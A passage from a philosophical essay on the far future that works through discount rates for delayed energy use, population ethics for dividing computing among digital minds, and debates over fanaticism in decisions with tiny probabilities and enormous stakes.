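Using the more realistic machine barely changes the limit. A gain of 300 million after 270 billion years also requires a rate below about 7 in 100 billion, because the smaller gain comes sooner. The shape of the value curve matters much more. If value is logarithmic, with k at one trillion, increasing the number of lives from 10⁵⁸ to 10⁸⁸ multiplies value by only about 1.65, and the limit for a trillion-year wait falls to about 5 in 10 trillion. If value saturates, waiting gains practically nothing, and even the slightest impatience rules it out.

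Over 50 years, discounting at 7 in 100 billion a year reduces the value of a benefit by less than four parts in a billion, so no study of people's savings or medical choices could distinguish this rate from one ten times higher, or from zero. But over a trillion years, discounting at ten times the limit would reduce the value of the energy by a factor of 10²⁷⁰, even after counting the gain from cooling.

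People's attitudes support two clearer but conflicting answers. If the impatience people show about their own lives is the right guide, the rate is probably at least a noticeable fraction of a percent, and the civilisation should use the energy now. Bostrom's 2026 paper, for example, treats 3% as a medium rate. Many philosophers think instead that a person's well-being matters equally whenever she lives, which makes the rate zero. Sandberg and colleagues cite John Broome's related point that it makes sense to discount the price of commodities, but perhaps not well-being itself.

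The discount rate also affects how much delay is worth accepting for safety. In the simple calculation above, where nothing before expansion counts, reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies only about four months of delay at a 3% rate, but ten years at 0.1%. As Bostrom says, his original argument still holds with some discounting, but his figure of 10 million years requires a rate of about one in a billion per year or less.

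Sandberg and colleagues also question whether a wait should be measured in calendar time. Digital minds could pause themselves and wake up a trillion years later, feeling that no time had passed. Someone who dislikes waiting because it is tedious would then have no reason to discount the gain, but someone who cares less about events simply because they are far in the future would still discount it. People have never needed to distinguish these two reasons, because long waits have always felt long to them.

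Even a perfectly patient civilisation would have to consider the risk of losing its energy store while it slept. If the chance of loss were above about one in 14 billion each year, the risk over a trillion years would outweigh a 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting. Sandberg and colleagues expect a sleeping civilisation to leave machines awake to watch its territory, stop its own members from starting early and prevent younger species from launching probes. Those machines would need to work for about 70 times the present age of the universe.

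## Spending computing power on many minds or few

Once a civilisation spends its energy on computing, it has to decide how many digital minds to run and how well off each should be. With a fixed amount of computing power, more minds means less for each. Population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, offers several rules for this choice. Rules that sound similar can lead to populations that differ in size by a factor of thousands.

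### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that N identical minds share a budget of C units of computing equally, so that each gets c = C/N. Let c₀ be the amount at which a mind's life is neutral, neither good nor bad for it, and let welfare rise with the logarithm of c:

w = ln(c/c₀)

Each doubling of a mind's computing power then adds about 0.69 to its welfare. Nobody knows how a digital mind's welfare would depend on its computing power, so this curve is only an illustration.

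On the total view, the sum to maximise is

N × ln(C/(N c₀))

An extra mind contributes its own welfare, w, but takes computing power from the others, which lowers their combined welfare by about 1 unit. Adding minds therefore raises total welfare until w falls to 1. At that point c is e times c₀, or about 2.7c₀.

Someone who believes in a critical welfare level k subtracts k from the welfare of each life before adding them up, so a life below that level makes the world worse. (This k is unrelated to the k in the earlier value curves.) The same calculation gives c = e^(1+k) × c₀ and a welfare of 1 + k for each mind. The average view ranks populations by their average welfare. Splitting the budget among more minds lowers that average, so on this view the whole budget should go to a single mind.

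The table uses a budget of 10⁵⁸c₀. That is roughly Bostrom's estimate for the reachable universe if a neutral mind needs about as much computing as an emulated human life.

| Rule | Computing per mind | Welfare of each mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 2.7c₀ | 1 | 3.7 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Critical level of 1 | 7.4c₀ | 2 | 1.4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| Critical level of 10 | 60,000c₀ | 11 | 1.7 × 10⁵³ |
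| Average view | 10⁵⁸c₀ | 134 | 1 |

Raising the critical level by one unit divides the size of the best population by about 2.7, so a critical level of 10 makes it about 22,000 times smaller than on the total view. The best plan at that level has 1.7 × 10⁵³ minds, and on the total view it achieves about one two-thousandth of the value the budget could produce. With a critical level of 10, the total view's best plan is worse than an empty universe, because every mind in it falls 9 units short of that level. Its negative value is about 200,000 times as large as the positive value of the best plan.

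Two people who share a moral theory, the total view, could end up just as far apart if they disagree about how much computing a neutral life takes, because subtracting k from everyone's welfare has exactly the same effect on this curve as multiplying c₀ by eᵏ.

The size of the gap also depends on the welfare curve. If welfare is √(c/c₀) − 1, the total view favours giving each mind 4c₀ and a critical level of 10 favours 484c₀, so the populations differ by a factor of 121 instead of 22,000. If welfare rises linearly, as c/c₀ − 1, a single mind is best even on the total view, because each additional mind uses c₀ just to reach neutral welfare.

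*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that if a mind's welfare grows more slowly than the computing power it uses, total welfare is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds, and if welfare grows faster, with a few giant ones. It would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers noticed that the total view favours large populations long before anyone thought of running minds on computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes Henry Sidgwick's rule that a population should grow until its total happiness, rather than its average, is greatest. In 1984, Derek Parfit pointed out that the total view implies that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life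 barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

The computing example has the same structure. Sharing the budget among ten billion minds would give each a welfare of about 111, but the total view favours 3.7 × 10⁵⁷ minds with a welfare of 1. The budget makes this result slightly less extreme, because minds very close to neutral would use almost all their computing power just to reach neutral. Total welfare therefore peaks well before welfare per mind falls that low.

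Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, argues that we should accept the conclusion, and supports it with three imaginary worlds.

| World | Inhabitants | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| A+ | The same people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Z | All 100 million people at 3 | 300 million |

A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more welfare in total and share it equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, Z is better than A. A similar argument works for any size of population and any positive level of welfare, however low.

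The critical-level and average views avoid this because neither ranks A+ above A. With a critical level of 10, each newcomer counts as −9, and together these losses far outweigh the extra unit for the original million. On the average view, A+ is worse because average welfare falls from 100 to 2.

Huemer thinks these views have worse implications than the one they avoid. A critical-level view that sets the level at 10 implies that a world of 13 million people at welfare 1 is worse than a world of a million people in torment at −100. The average view can favour adding a few unhappy people over adding many slightly happy ones.

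The average view also makes the best number of new minds depend on people long dead. Creating one mind is best only if nobody else has ever lived. Suppose the 100 billion or so people born so far had an average welfare of 1. A single new mind would barely raise the average across history, and the best plan would be to create about ten trillion minds with a welfare of 104 each. If the people born so far had an average welfare of 50 instead, the best number would be about half as large. Parfit made a similar objection when he said that research in Egyptology can't be relevant to whether we should have children.

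Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, finds a gap in another of Parfit's arguments. Parfit thought it plausible that more people could always make up for some slight loss of welfare. He inferred that a series of slight losses, each outweighed by a larger population, would eventually lead to lives barely worth living. But the losses could keep shrinking, so that welfare falls from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, and so on without ever reaching 50.

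If Broome is right, someone can believe that numbers matter and still deny that enough barely worthwhile lives would be better than ten billion wonderful ones. Broome's criticism doesn't affect Huemer's argument, which goes from A to Z in two steps.

### Minds that get more from the same resources

The calculation so far assumes that every mind is alike. If designs differ, the total view favours giving all the computing to the most efficient one, even if it produces only 1% more welfare per unit of computing than any other, because the total welfare from a design is proportional to the computing it gets.

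Robert Nozick used this feature of the theory against utilitarians in 1974. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose, so utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to them. Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human life, but he noted that a large enough population has the same effect.

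Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that beings with a superhuman efficiency at getting well-being from resources may become possible. They call such a being a "super-beneficiary", a less insulting term than "utility monster". Digital minds could copy themselves quickly, live on few resources and think thousands of times faster than people. If the energy that keeps a person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, the same energy would support 120 times as much life.

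Engineered minds might also feel more pleasure than evolved ones. Natural selection would have favored pain more intense than pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal can improve them as much. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance. On the theory that welfare consists of getting what you want, they could even secure a mind's welfare by making it want only something trivial, such as for the universe to contain at least fourteen stars.

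The case for super-beneficiaries is strongest when it rests on minds that need few resources to live and think fast, because almost any theory of welfare would count these traits in their favour. It is weaker when it rests on minds with trivial desires. Many people would deny that a mind has a wonderful life just because it wants there to be at least fourteen stars and there are, and some theories exclude such desires as unreasonable.

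*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish the claim of a single digital mind, whose interests might be stronger than any person's, from the claims of a trillion ordinary digital minds, whose interests might be stronger when combined. The distinction matters because someone who compares individuals' claims one at a time might refuse to let a person starve to give a trillion minds a slight benefit each, but would find it harder to refuse a single mind that would lose far more than that person.

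The problem also arises without utilitarianism. A government that paid every mind an equal basic income would have to cut the payment as digital minds multiplied, until it was too small to keep a human alive. If it tried instead to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money would go to the minds with the lowest living costs.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and people get 0.01%. This is 99.99% as good as possible on the total view, and they guess it might be more than 90% as good as possible for people. The logarithmic curve gives a similar figure. Each of 8 billion people would have a welfare of about 111 if they shared the whole budget, and about 102, or 92% as much, if they shared 0.01% of it.

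The harder problem is protecting the people's share once digital minds vastly outnumber them. One proposal is to create minds that want to uphold the arrangement, but engineering someone's preferences to get her consent is morally doubtful.

### Whether to trust intuitions about huge populations

Huemer thinks the case against the Repugnant Conclusion rests almost entirely on how wrong it seems. John Broome had already argued in 2004 that nobody should trust such reactions to tens of billions of people, because "these numbers are beyond intuition". Jacobsson (2019), in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases*, recounts Broome's comparison with engineering, where intuition may be good enough for building a small bridge but not for spanning a broad river, which requires theory.

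Huemer adds specific reasons to distrust intuition here. When people compare A with Z, they may be asking which world they would rather live in, and so ignoring the number of inhabitants. They also picture a million and a billion in much the same way, and they underestimate how much small amounts add up to. Folding a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times would make it about 18 million miles thick, but most people guess less than a hundred feet.

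His last reason is that people are bad at judging low-quality lives, and may mistake a life with a welfare of −1 for one with a welfare of 2. On the logarithmic curve, misplacing the neutral point by that much changes the best population size by a factor of 20.

Joshua Greene and Adam Cureton have made similar arguments that rely more on psychology. Mogensen (2022) replies to all four philosophers in *Against Large Number Scepticism*. He considers scope insensitivity, psychophysical numbing, the limits of the brain's basic number systems, and the finding that single victims move people more than groups do. He argues that none of this evidence should convince us to dismiss intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion.

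There is at least one good reason to doubt that the survey evidence applies to the Repugnant Conclusion. Unlike the shoppers in the bird survey, someone considering the Repugnant Conclusion compares two populations directly and only has to say which is better. She can know that one is a billion times larger without picturing everyone in it.

Pummer (2013), in *Intuitions about large number cases*, considers the claim that enough mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, would be worse than one person's two years of torture. Many people reject this claim however many hangnail pains there are. A sceptic can reply that these people cannot imagine billions of years' worth of minor pains.

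Pummer asks what people would think if they could grasp huge amounts of hangnail pain. He starts with amounts they can grasp, asking whether the torture is worse than 4 years of hangnail pain, then 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. He argues that if some huge amount would eventually seem worse than the torture, people's confidence that the torture is worse should begin to fall as the number of years rises. For many people it doesn't, so he concludes that they would probably still think the torture worse if they could imagine any amount of hangnail pain.

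Sceptics should therefore explain why they expect the intuition to reverse. But the extrapolation has the same weakness as extending a value curve. If the torture were as bad as a trillion years of hangnail pain, going from 4 years to 128 would close about a ten-billionth of the gap, and nobody would notice a loss of confidence that small. Steady confidence up to 128 years is consistent with either a reversal at a trillion years or no reversal.

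Jacobsson raises a different objection to Broome, which is that the conclusion can seem wrong even when the numbers are small. Jacobsson also discusses Johan Gustafsson's view that extreme trade-offs, rather than large numbers, mislead us. If Gustafsson is right, using smaller populations wouldn't make our intuitions reliable.

### How people judge populations in experiments

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Several used a scale on which −100 is the worst suffering imaginable, 0 is neutral and +100 is the greatest bliss. In one, people compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at +100 with larger but less happy ones. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and resource shortages. The table shows average answers, where 1 means the smaller civilisation is definitely better, 4 means they are equally good,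 and 7 means the larger one is definitely better.

| Larger civilisation | Answering by gut feeling | After reflecting |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at +90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at +70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at +50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at +50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at +50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

The sceptics can point to the last three rows, where a ten-thousandfold increase in population moved the average answer by less than 0.3 points. But an inability to grasp billions can't explain why participants already preferred the small civilisation when the alternative had fifty times as much total welfare and 100,000 people, about as many as fit in a very large stadium.

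None of the three simple rules fits the whole table. On the average view, 1,000 people at +100 would be better than 100,000 at +90, but most participants leaned the other way. On the total view, the larger civilisation would be better in every row. A critical level of about 70 would explain the first three rows, but it would also make a billion people at +50 far worse than 100,000, whereas they seemed slightly better to participants.

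One rule that does fit multiplies the level of welfare everyone has by n/(n + m), where n is the population size and m is a constant. Under this rule, value rises almost in proportion to population while n is much smaller than m, and hardly at all once n is much larger. Huemer calls such theories variable-value theories. If 100,000 people at +70 are exactly as good as 1,000 at +100, m is about 435, and the rule then gives the right preference in the other four rows. With that value of m, the best use of the computing budget is to run about 53,000 minds in the entire reachable universe.

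Few people would want to use a number inferred from an online questionnaire to decide the future of 20 billion galaxies. Other answers in the same research fit this rule less well. When everyone was equally happy, participants preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 (an average answer of 5.12), but slightly preferred 1 billion to 10 billion (an average of 3.71). The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. Some participants mentioned overcrowding in their comments despite the instructions.

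Participants gave suffering more weight than happiness in some experiments but not others. They thought that about 62% of a population had to be happy for its existence to be good overall, even when happiness and suffering were equally intense, though the most common answer was 51%. But they thought adding one very happy person to a world made it better by about as much as adding one very unhappy person made it worse. They judged that both changes mattered more in an empty world than in one with 10 billion people who were neither happy nor unhappy.

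One experiment comes close to testing Huemer's step from A to A+. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 at +10, who lived too far away ever to meet them. The average answer favoured leaving the extra people out, at 2.71 by gut feeling and 3.39 after reflection. The experiment differs from Huemer's case in that the original people gain nothing, but it casts doubt on his claim that the principles behind the step are firm and widely shared intuitions.

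In the matching question about suffering, participants tended to think that adding 1,000 people at −90 to a world of 1,000 people at −100 would make it better, since that raises the average. But when asked in general terms, they said that adding unhappy people was bad. The numbers were small enough to grasp, so people's judgments about populations can be unreliable for reasons other than scale. Reflection led participants to give only modestly more weight to totals.

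David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations of the research for the review organisation The Unjournal, calls it a strong start that needs follow-up. The participants were all American, and most came from a single online platform. Their answers are better evidence of how people first react to these questions than of what they would believe after thinking about them at length.

### What is left without those intuitions

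Broome advises relying on theory when numbers are large, but a theory of population needs premises, and support for those premises depends at some point on intuition. Huemer's argument still works if we discard only intuitions about huge numbers, because it can be made with small ones. World A could contain 10 people, A+ could add 990 others, and Z could contain 1,000 people at a welfare of 3. Anyone who accepts both steps at that size has a reason to think the total matters. Extending that conclusion to 10⁵⁷ minds also requires assuming that the same principles hold at every scale. Linear value requires a similar assumption.

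Many specialists also give the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion less weight than the name suggests. In Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues' *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a large group of philosophers and economists agree that a theory of population can be acceptable even if it implies the conclusion. This removes an obstacle to the total view but doesn't show that the view is right.

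Variable-value theories are just as unhelpful without intuitions about particular populations, because we have no other way to decide where numbers should stop mattering. The best number of minds is 53,000 if the parameter m is 435, about a trillion if m is ten billion, and about 8 × 10²¹ if m is 10²⁰. We can't use intuitions about small populations to choose between the last two values of m.

Compromise is also harder here than between people and super-beneficiaries. If half the budget were spent as the total view recommends, it would still create more than 10⁵⁷ minds with a welfare of 1. Someone who believes in a critical level of 10 would consider that an enormous harm wherever it happened, and nothing done with the other half could make up for it.

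On the logarithmic curve, all these rules still imply that a given number of identical minds should share computing power equally, and that no mind should have a welfare below 1. The total view therefore sets an upper limit on the population, and the rules differ in how far below that limit to stop.

A civilisation has reason to begin with relatively few minds, each very well off, because it can add more later but can't reduce the number quickly without killing some of them. If its energy would last a billion years, it would lose about a millionth of the achievable value on the total view by keeping its population small for a thousand years while it thought, and less if it stored the unused energy. The main danger is that the first minds would grow used to their share and refuse to divide it.

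## Dyson's Wager and the case for fanaticism

A civilisation deciding how many minds to run is limited by the energy it can reach. It would choose differently if some project had a minute chance of removing that limit. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) gives a small-scale version in which someone can donate $2,000 either to a malaria charity, whose bednets would prevent one death for certain, or to speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the research succeeded, minds living blissful lives might run on positronium indefinitely.

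Wilkinson calls this Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. In 1979 Dyson argued that a civilisation could do an infinite amount of computing with a finite store of energy if it hibernated between bursts of activity. The scheme works only if the universe keeps cooling forever. If dark energy stays constant, the temperature eventually stops falling and the scheme fails. The research is therefore very unlikely to succeed, but Wilkinson's argument requires only that the chance of success be above zero.

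### What the wager is worth

Suppose the donation has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making the research succeed. On the total view, if creating a blissful life is as good as saving one, the research has the higher expected value whenever success would bring more than 10¹⁰⁰ blissful lives. That is more than the reachable universe could hold. A 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ digital lives is worth only 10⁻⁴² of a life. But one chance in 10⁵⁰ of filling the reachable universe with them would be worth 100 million lives.

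Wilkinson's wager offers infinitely many lives, but the formal statement of fanaticism uses only finite amounts. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that L_risky is better than L_safe, where

- L_risky has value V with probability ε, and value 0 otherwise;
- L_safe has value v for certain.

A fanatic can turn down many long shots because their prizes are too small for the odds, but she can't turn one down on the grounds that no prize would be large enough.

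Fanaticism doesn't require linear value. On the logarithmic curve with k at one trillion, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance can still beat saving one life, but the prize would have to be a number of lives about 4 × 10⁸⁷ digits long. On the saturating curve no prize is enough, because nothing is worth more than a trillion lives. Even the average view can lead to fanaticism, since one blissful life, if long enough, could raise the average by any amount.

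Most people would give the money to the malaria charity. Wilkinson shares this intuition but distrusts it, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies show that people often treat 1% as zero when they shouldn't, but not that it is a mistake to treat 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as zero.

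The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value works well only over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough to take such an unlikely gamble that many times. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so fanatical choices would eventually produce good results. This reply is more convincing for independent gambles than for Dyson's Wager, because if the universe has the wrong structure for positronium computing, every bet on it fails.

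### A series of small trades

Someone could avoid fanaticism by rejecting expected value theory, so Wilkinson looks for arguments that don't rely on it. The first, from Nick Beckstead, starts with saving one life for certain. The next option is a 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives. Each later option gives up another millionth of the remaining probability for a vastly larger number of lives. Each trade seems clearly worthwhile, but after about 230 million of them, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10¹⁰⁰. If every option is better than the one before, this last one must be better than saving one life for certain.

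The argument's first premise is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The second is that a large enough prize can always make up for some fixed, slight reduction in probability. A critic can deny the second premise and say that at some point the trades stop being worth making. Wilkinson accepts that this might seem a small concession to make to avoid fanaticism.

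Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, use the same reasoning to set up a paradox. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. The person makes 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

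Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value gambles must be reckless, timid or intransitive. On a reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, it is better to give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. On a timid theory, a slight extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much larger the prize becomes. On an intransitive theory, every swap is an improvement, but the last ticket is not better than the first. They find all three hard to accept. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think it would be fair to take the paradox as a reason to doubt it.

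If x now stands for years of life and k is one trillion years, the value curves show where different people would stop swapping. Someone with linear value would make all 50,000 swaps. Someone with saturating value would make 13, which would give her a 98.7% chance of ten trillion years. She would then refuse a 98.6% chance of a hundred trillion. If k were 10²⁰ years, she would make 21 swaps. Someone with logarithmic value would stop after about 1,011 swaps, but only because the devil's prizes grow too slowly. If he raised the exponent by slightly more than 0.1% each time, she would keep swapping.

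Someone whose ticket already offers ten trillion years has so much to lose that refusing to go on may seem sensible. Beckstead and Thomas have a further argument in which no single step risks so much. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance that a machine will save 1,000 lives. Someone offers to modify the machine so that, if the raffle is won, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives 1% of the time. The next modification raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. Each change multiplies the number of lives likely to be saved in a win by ten, and saves one fewer life in the unlikely case. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who holds a timid theory and prefers the original raffle must reject at least one of these changes, and it is hard to see which.

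### Whether scale should matter

Wilkinson next asks what rejecting fanaticism implies about smaller benefits. Suppose no prize at probability ε is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Then either some prize at that probability is better than a smaller certain benefit, such as saving one life, or no prize at that probability is better than any certain benefit, however small.

In the first case, the ranking depends on scale. A probability ε of some prize is better than saving one life for certain, but it is no longer better if both the prize and the certain benefit are multiplied by 1,000. Wilkinson thinks this is a mistake, because multiplying both by the same number doesn't change the structure of the choice.

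In the second case, even a moment's relief from a headache, if certain, is at least as good as any prize at probability ε. There must then be two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even the most trivial prize at the higher one. A civilisation might have to give up a chance of filling a billion galaxies for a chance of slightly improving one afternoon, because the second chance is larger by one part in a trillion.

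A critic can avoid that absurdity by accepting that scale matters. On the saturating curve with k at one trillion, a 90% chance of two million lives is better than one million for certain. As both prizes grow in proportion, the ranking reverses when the certain option reaches about 2.2 trillion lives. The logarithmic curve also reverses it, at about 500 trillion, even though that curve is fanatical. So some fanatics, but not all, must also accept that scale matters. If value rises with the square root of the number of lives, for example, multiplying every prize by the same number never changes a ranking.

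Wilkinson defends scale independence by arguing that one more identical life always adds the same value, however many others there are. This is the assumption behind linear value, so someone who doubts it for 10⁵⁸ lives has little reason to accept it here.

### Lives in other galaxies and the distant past

Parfit's Egyptology objection is that the average view makes the best number of new minds depend on people long dead. Wilkinson argues, as do Beckstead and Thomas, that people who reject fanaticism face a similar objection even if they hold the total view. The table simplifies a proof from Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). A lottery with five equally likely results determines both what a risky option achieves here and how many people live in a distant galaxy that nobody here can affect.

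| Lives | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option here | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risky option here | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the safe option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the risky option | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options give a one in five chance of each total from 1 to 4. The remaining one in five chance gives 5 with the safe option and 6 with the risky one. The risky option is therefore better overall by stochastic dominance, the principle that a gamble is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. If the distant galaxy shouldn't affect the ranking, a 20% chance of six lives must also be better than one life for certain when we leave the galaxy out. The same reasoning works with 10¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes instead of five, and with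 any number of lives in place of one, which leads to fanaticism.

Few people would deny stochastic dominance, so a critic has to say that the distant galaxy can affect the ranking. Russell gives a reason to take that seriously by pointing out that separability, the general principle that unaffected lives never matter, conflicts with stochastic dominance.

To show this, Russell uses a lottery W that creates two lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but create one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. Separability then implies that having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and Y there. But an extra coin flip can link the lotteries. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails,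 X and Y swap results. Together they always create as many lives as two copies of W, so having X and Y can't be worse.

A fanatic can reply that the table relies on separability only for lotteries with a finite number of possible results, where no such contradiction arises. Russell leaves open whether that restricted principle is true, but suspects that any reason to believe it would also support the general one. A fanatic could say that only finite lotteries are physically possible, but if the size of prizes also has a physical limit, some probabilities will be too small for any possible prize to make the gamble worthwhile.

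A weaker principle, which concerns only known facts, holds that adding the same number of distant lives to every outcome shouldn't change how the options rank. Of the two saturating curves used earlier for bargaining over galaxies, x/(x + s) violates it. With s at one trillion, this curve makes ten trillion lives for certain better than a 90% chance of twenty trillion. But if 10¹⁵ good lives have already been lived elsewhere, the gamble is better.

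The exponential curve, k(1 − e^(−x/k)), obeys the principle, because extra lives in the background shrink every difference by the same factor. But if we extend it to bad lives, it falls without limit, and ever more steeply, a problem Russell illustrates with a similar curve. With k at one trillion, a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 231 trillion bad lives would be worse than a trillion bad lives for certain. Someone who used this curve would not be fanatical about happy lives but would be extremely fanatical about preventing misery. Russell proves that, given several other standard assumptions, anyone who accepts the weaker principle must be fanatical about good outcomes, bad ones or both.

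### Knowing what further research would show

Wilkinson considers another argument the most damaging to critics of fanaticism. Historians know relatively little about the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Suppose someone rejects fanaticism and also accepts that known facts about the past shouldn't change her ranking. Whatever archaeologists learned about the Indus Valley, she would say that some long shot was no better than saving one life for certain.

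However, if she is uncertain enough about how much good and bad there was in the Indus Valley, stochastic dominance makes the long shot better. Saving one life helps the world reach a given total only if everything else leaves it less than one life short. When the uncertainty is spread widely enough, that is less likely than the long shot succeeding. So she has to prefer the long shot now, even though she knows years of digging would lead her to withdraw that judgment, whatever she found.

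Nobody is that uncertain about the Indus Valley, because its population was limited, but we could be that uncertain about the rest of the universe. Wilkinson cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets makes many long shots better than safe options, at least down to odds of one in a billion and probably well below that. If Tarsney is right, stochastic dominance requires much seemingly fanatical behaviour even from people who reject fanaticism.

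Russell has a strong reply to the Indus Valley argument, which assumes that if one option would turn out no better than another whatever we learned, it isn't better now. Fanatics have to reject that principle too. On their view, a lottery with endlessly growing prizes can be better than each of its prizes. Suppose a fanatic can choose between two independent lotteries of this kind, one slightly better than the other. She should choose the better one. But once she learns her prize, whatever it is, she will wish she had chosen the other lottery.

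The premises therefore contradict the conclusion, so they can't all be true. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper, anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept at least three unappealing features. Russell's result means that fanatics face a version of one of them. In the later *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies to Russell and to a similar objection by Zachary Goodsell, arguing that the premises of an Egyptology argument can be justified. The dispute is now about how far to restrict principles that fail in their general form, and Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of the available views.

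### Leaving some gambles unranked

There may be other options besides fanaticism and its opposite. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that real decisions rarely involve choosing between a certainty and a tiny chance. For example, donating money to reduce the risk of human extinction slightly changes a probability that was already substantial. A thorough opponent of fanaticism would say that some sure improvement is better than a small enough change in the odds, whatever is at stake.

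Tarsney shows that this leads to a certain loss. Suppose a civilisation faces a million equally likely possibilities, and always prefers adding one unit of value to every possibility over a one in a million change in the chance of a much better outcome. It makes a million choices in turn, each of which adds one unit to every possibility but removes 1,000,001 units from a single possibility, a different one each time. By the end, every possibility has gained a million units and lost 1,000,001, so the civilisation is certain to be worse off even though it approved every step.

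A critic can avoid this result only by accepting circular preferences, denying that a guaranteed better outcome is preferable to a guaranteed worse one, or claiming that some outcome is so good that nothing could improve it. Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which people may leave some gambles unranked and so can refuse many long shots without being committed to refusing them all. Tarsney's short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) examines the cases for and against fanaticism in decisions made for moral reasons.

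The middle position is consistent, but it doesn't always settle what to choose. If a civilisation has no ranking between a utopia and a long shot at something larger, it may choose either. Tarsney suggests that it could treat each choice as a commitment that limits later ones. Two civilisations with the same values and evidence could then end up with opposite policies just because they faced their choices in a different order.

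People who merely suspect that fanaticism might be true face another problem. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who divides her confidence between several moral theories and combines their value curves into a weighted sum,

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

where each weight α is above zero. If one of the curves rises without limit, so does the sum. Someone who gave a weight of 99% to a saturating curve and 1% to a linear one would be as fanatical as someone who had no doubts, though she would need prizes 100 times as large. She could avoid this by following only the theory she finds most likely, but then she would ignore a theory she considered 49% likely.

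*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, rejects the demand for a formal theory in such cases. It argues that people made decisions without one for most of history and can set the theory aside if it leads to paradox. This is good advice for someone with $2,000, who can rely on ordinary judgments about charity, but it is less useful for dividing galaxies, because no such judgments exist there.

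### What a fanatical civilisation would do with its galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that nobody can create an infinite amount of good. It must divide vast resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite good. A fanatical civilisation would probably spend nearly everything on the search. Fanaticism implies that, however small the chance of success, some finite prize at those odds is better than the utopia, and an infinite prize at the same odds would be better still. Each failure would make success less likely, but the search would continue as long as the chance stayed above zero.

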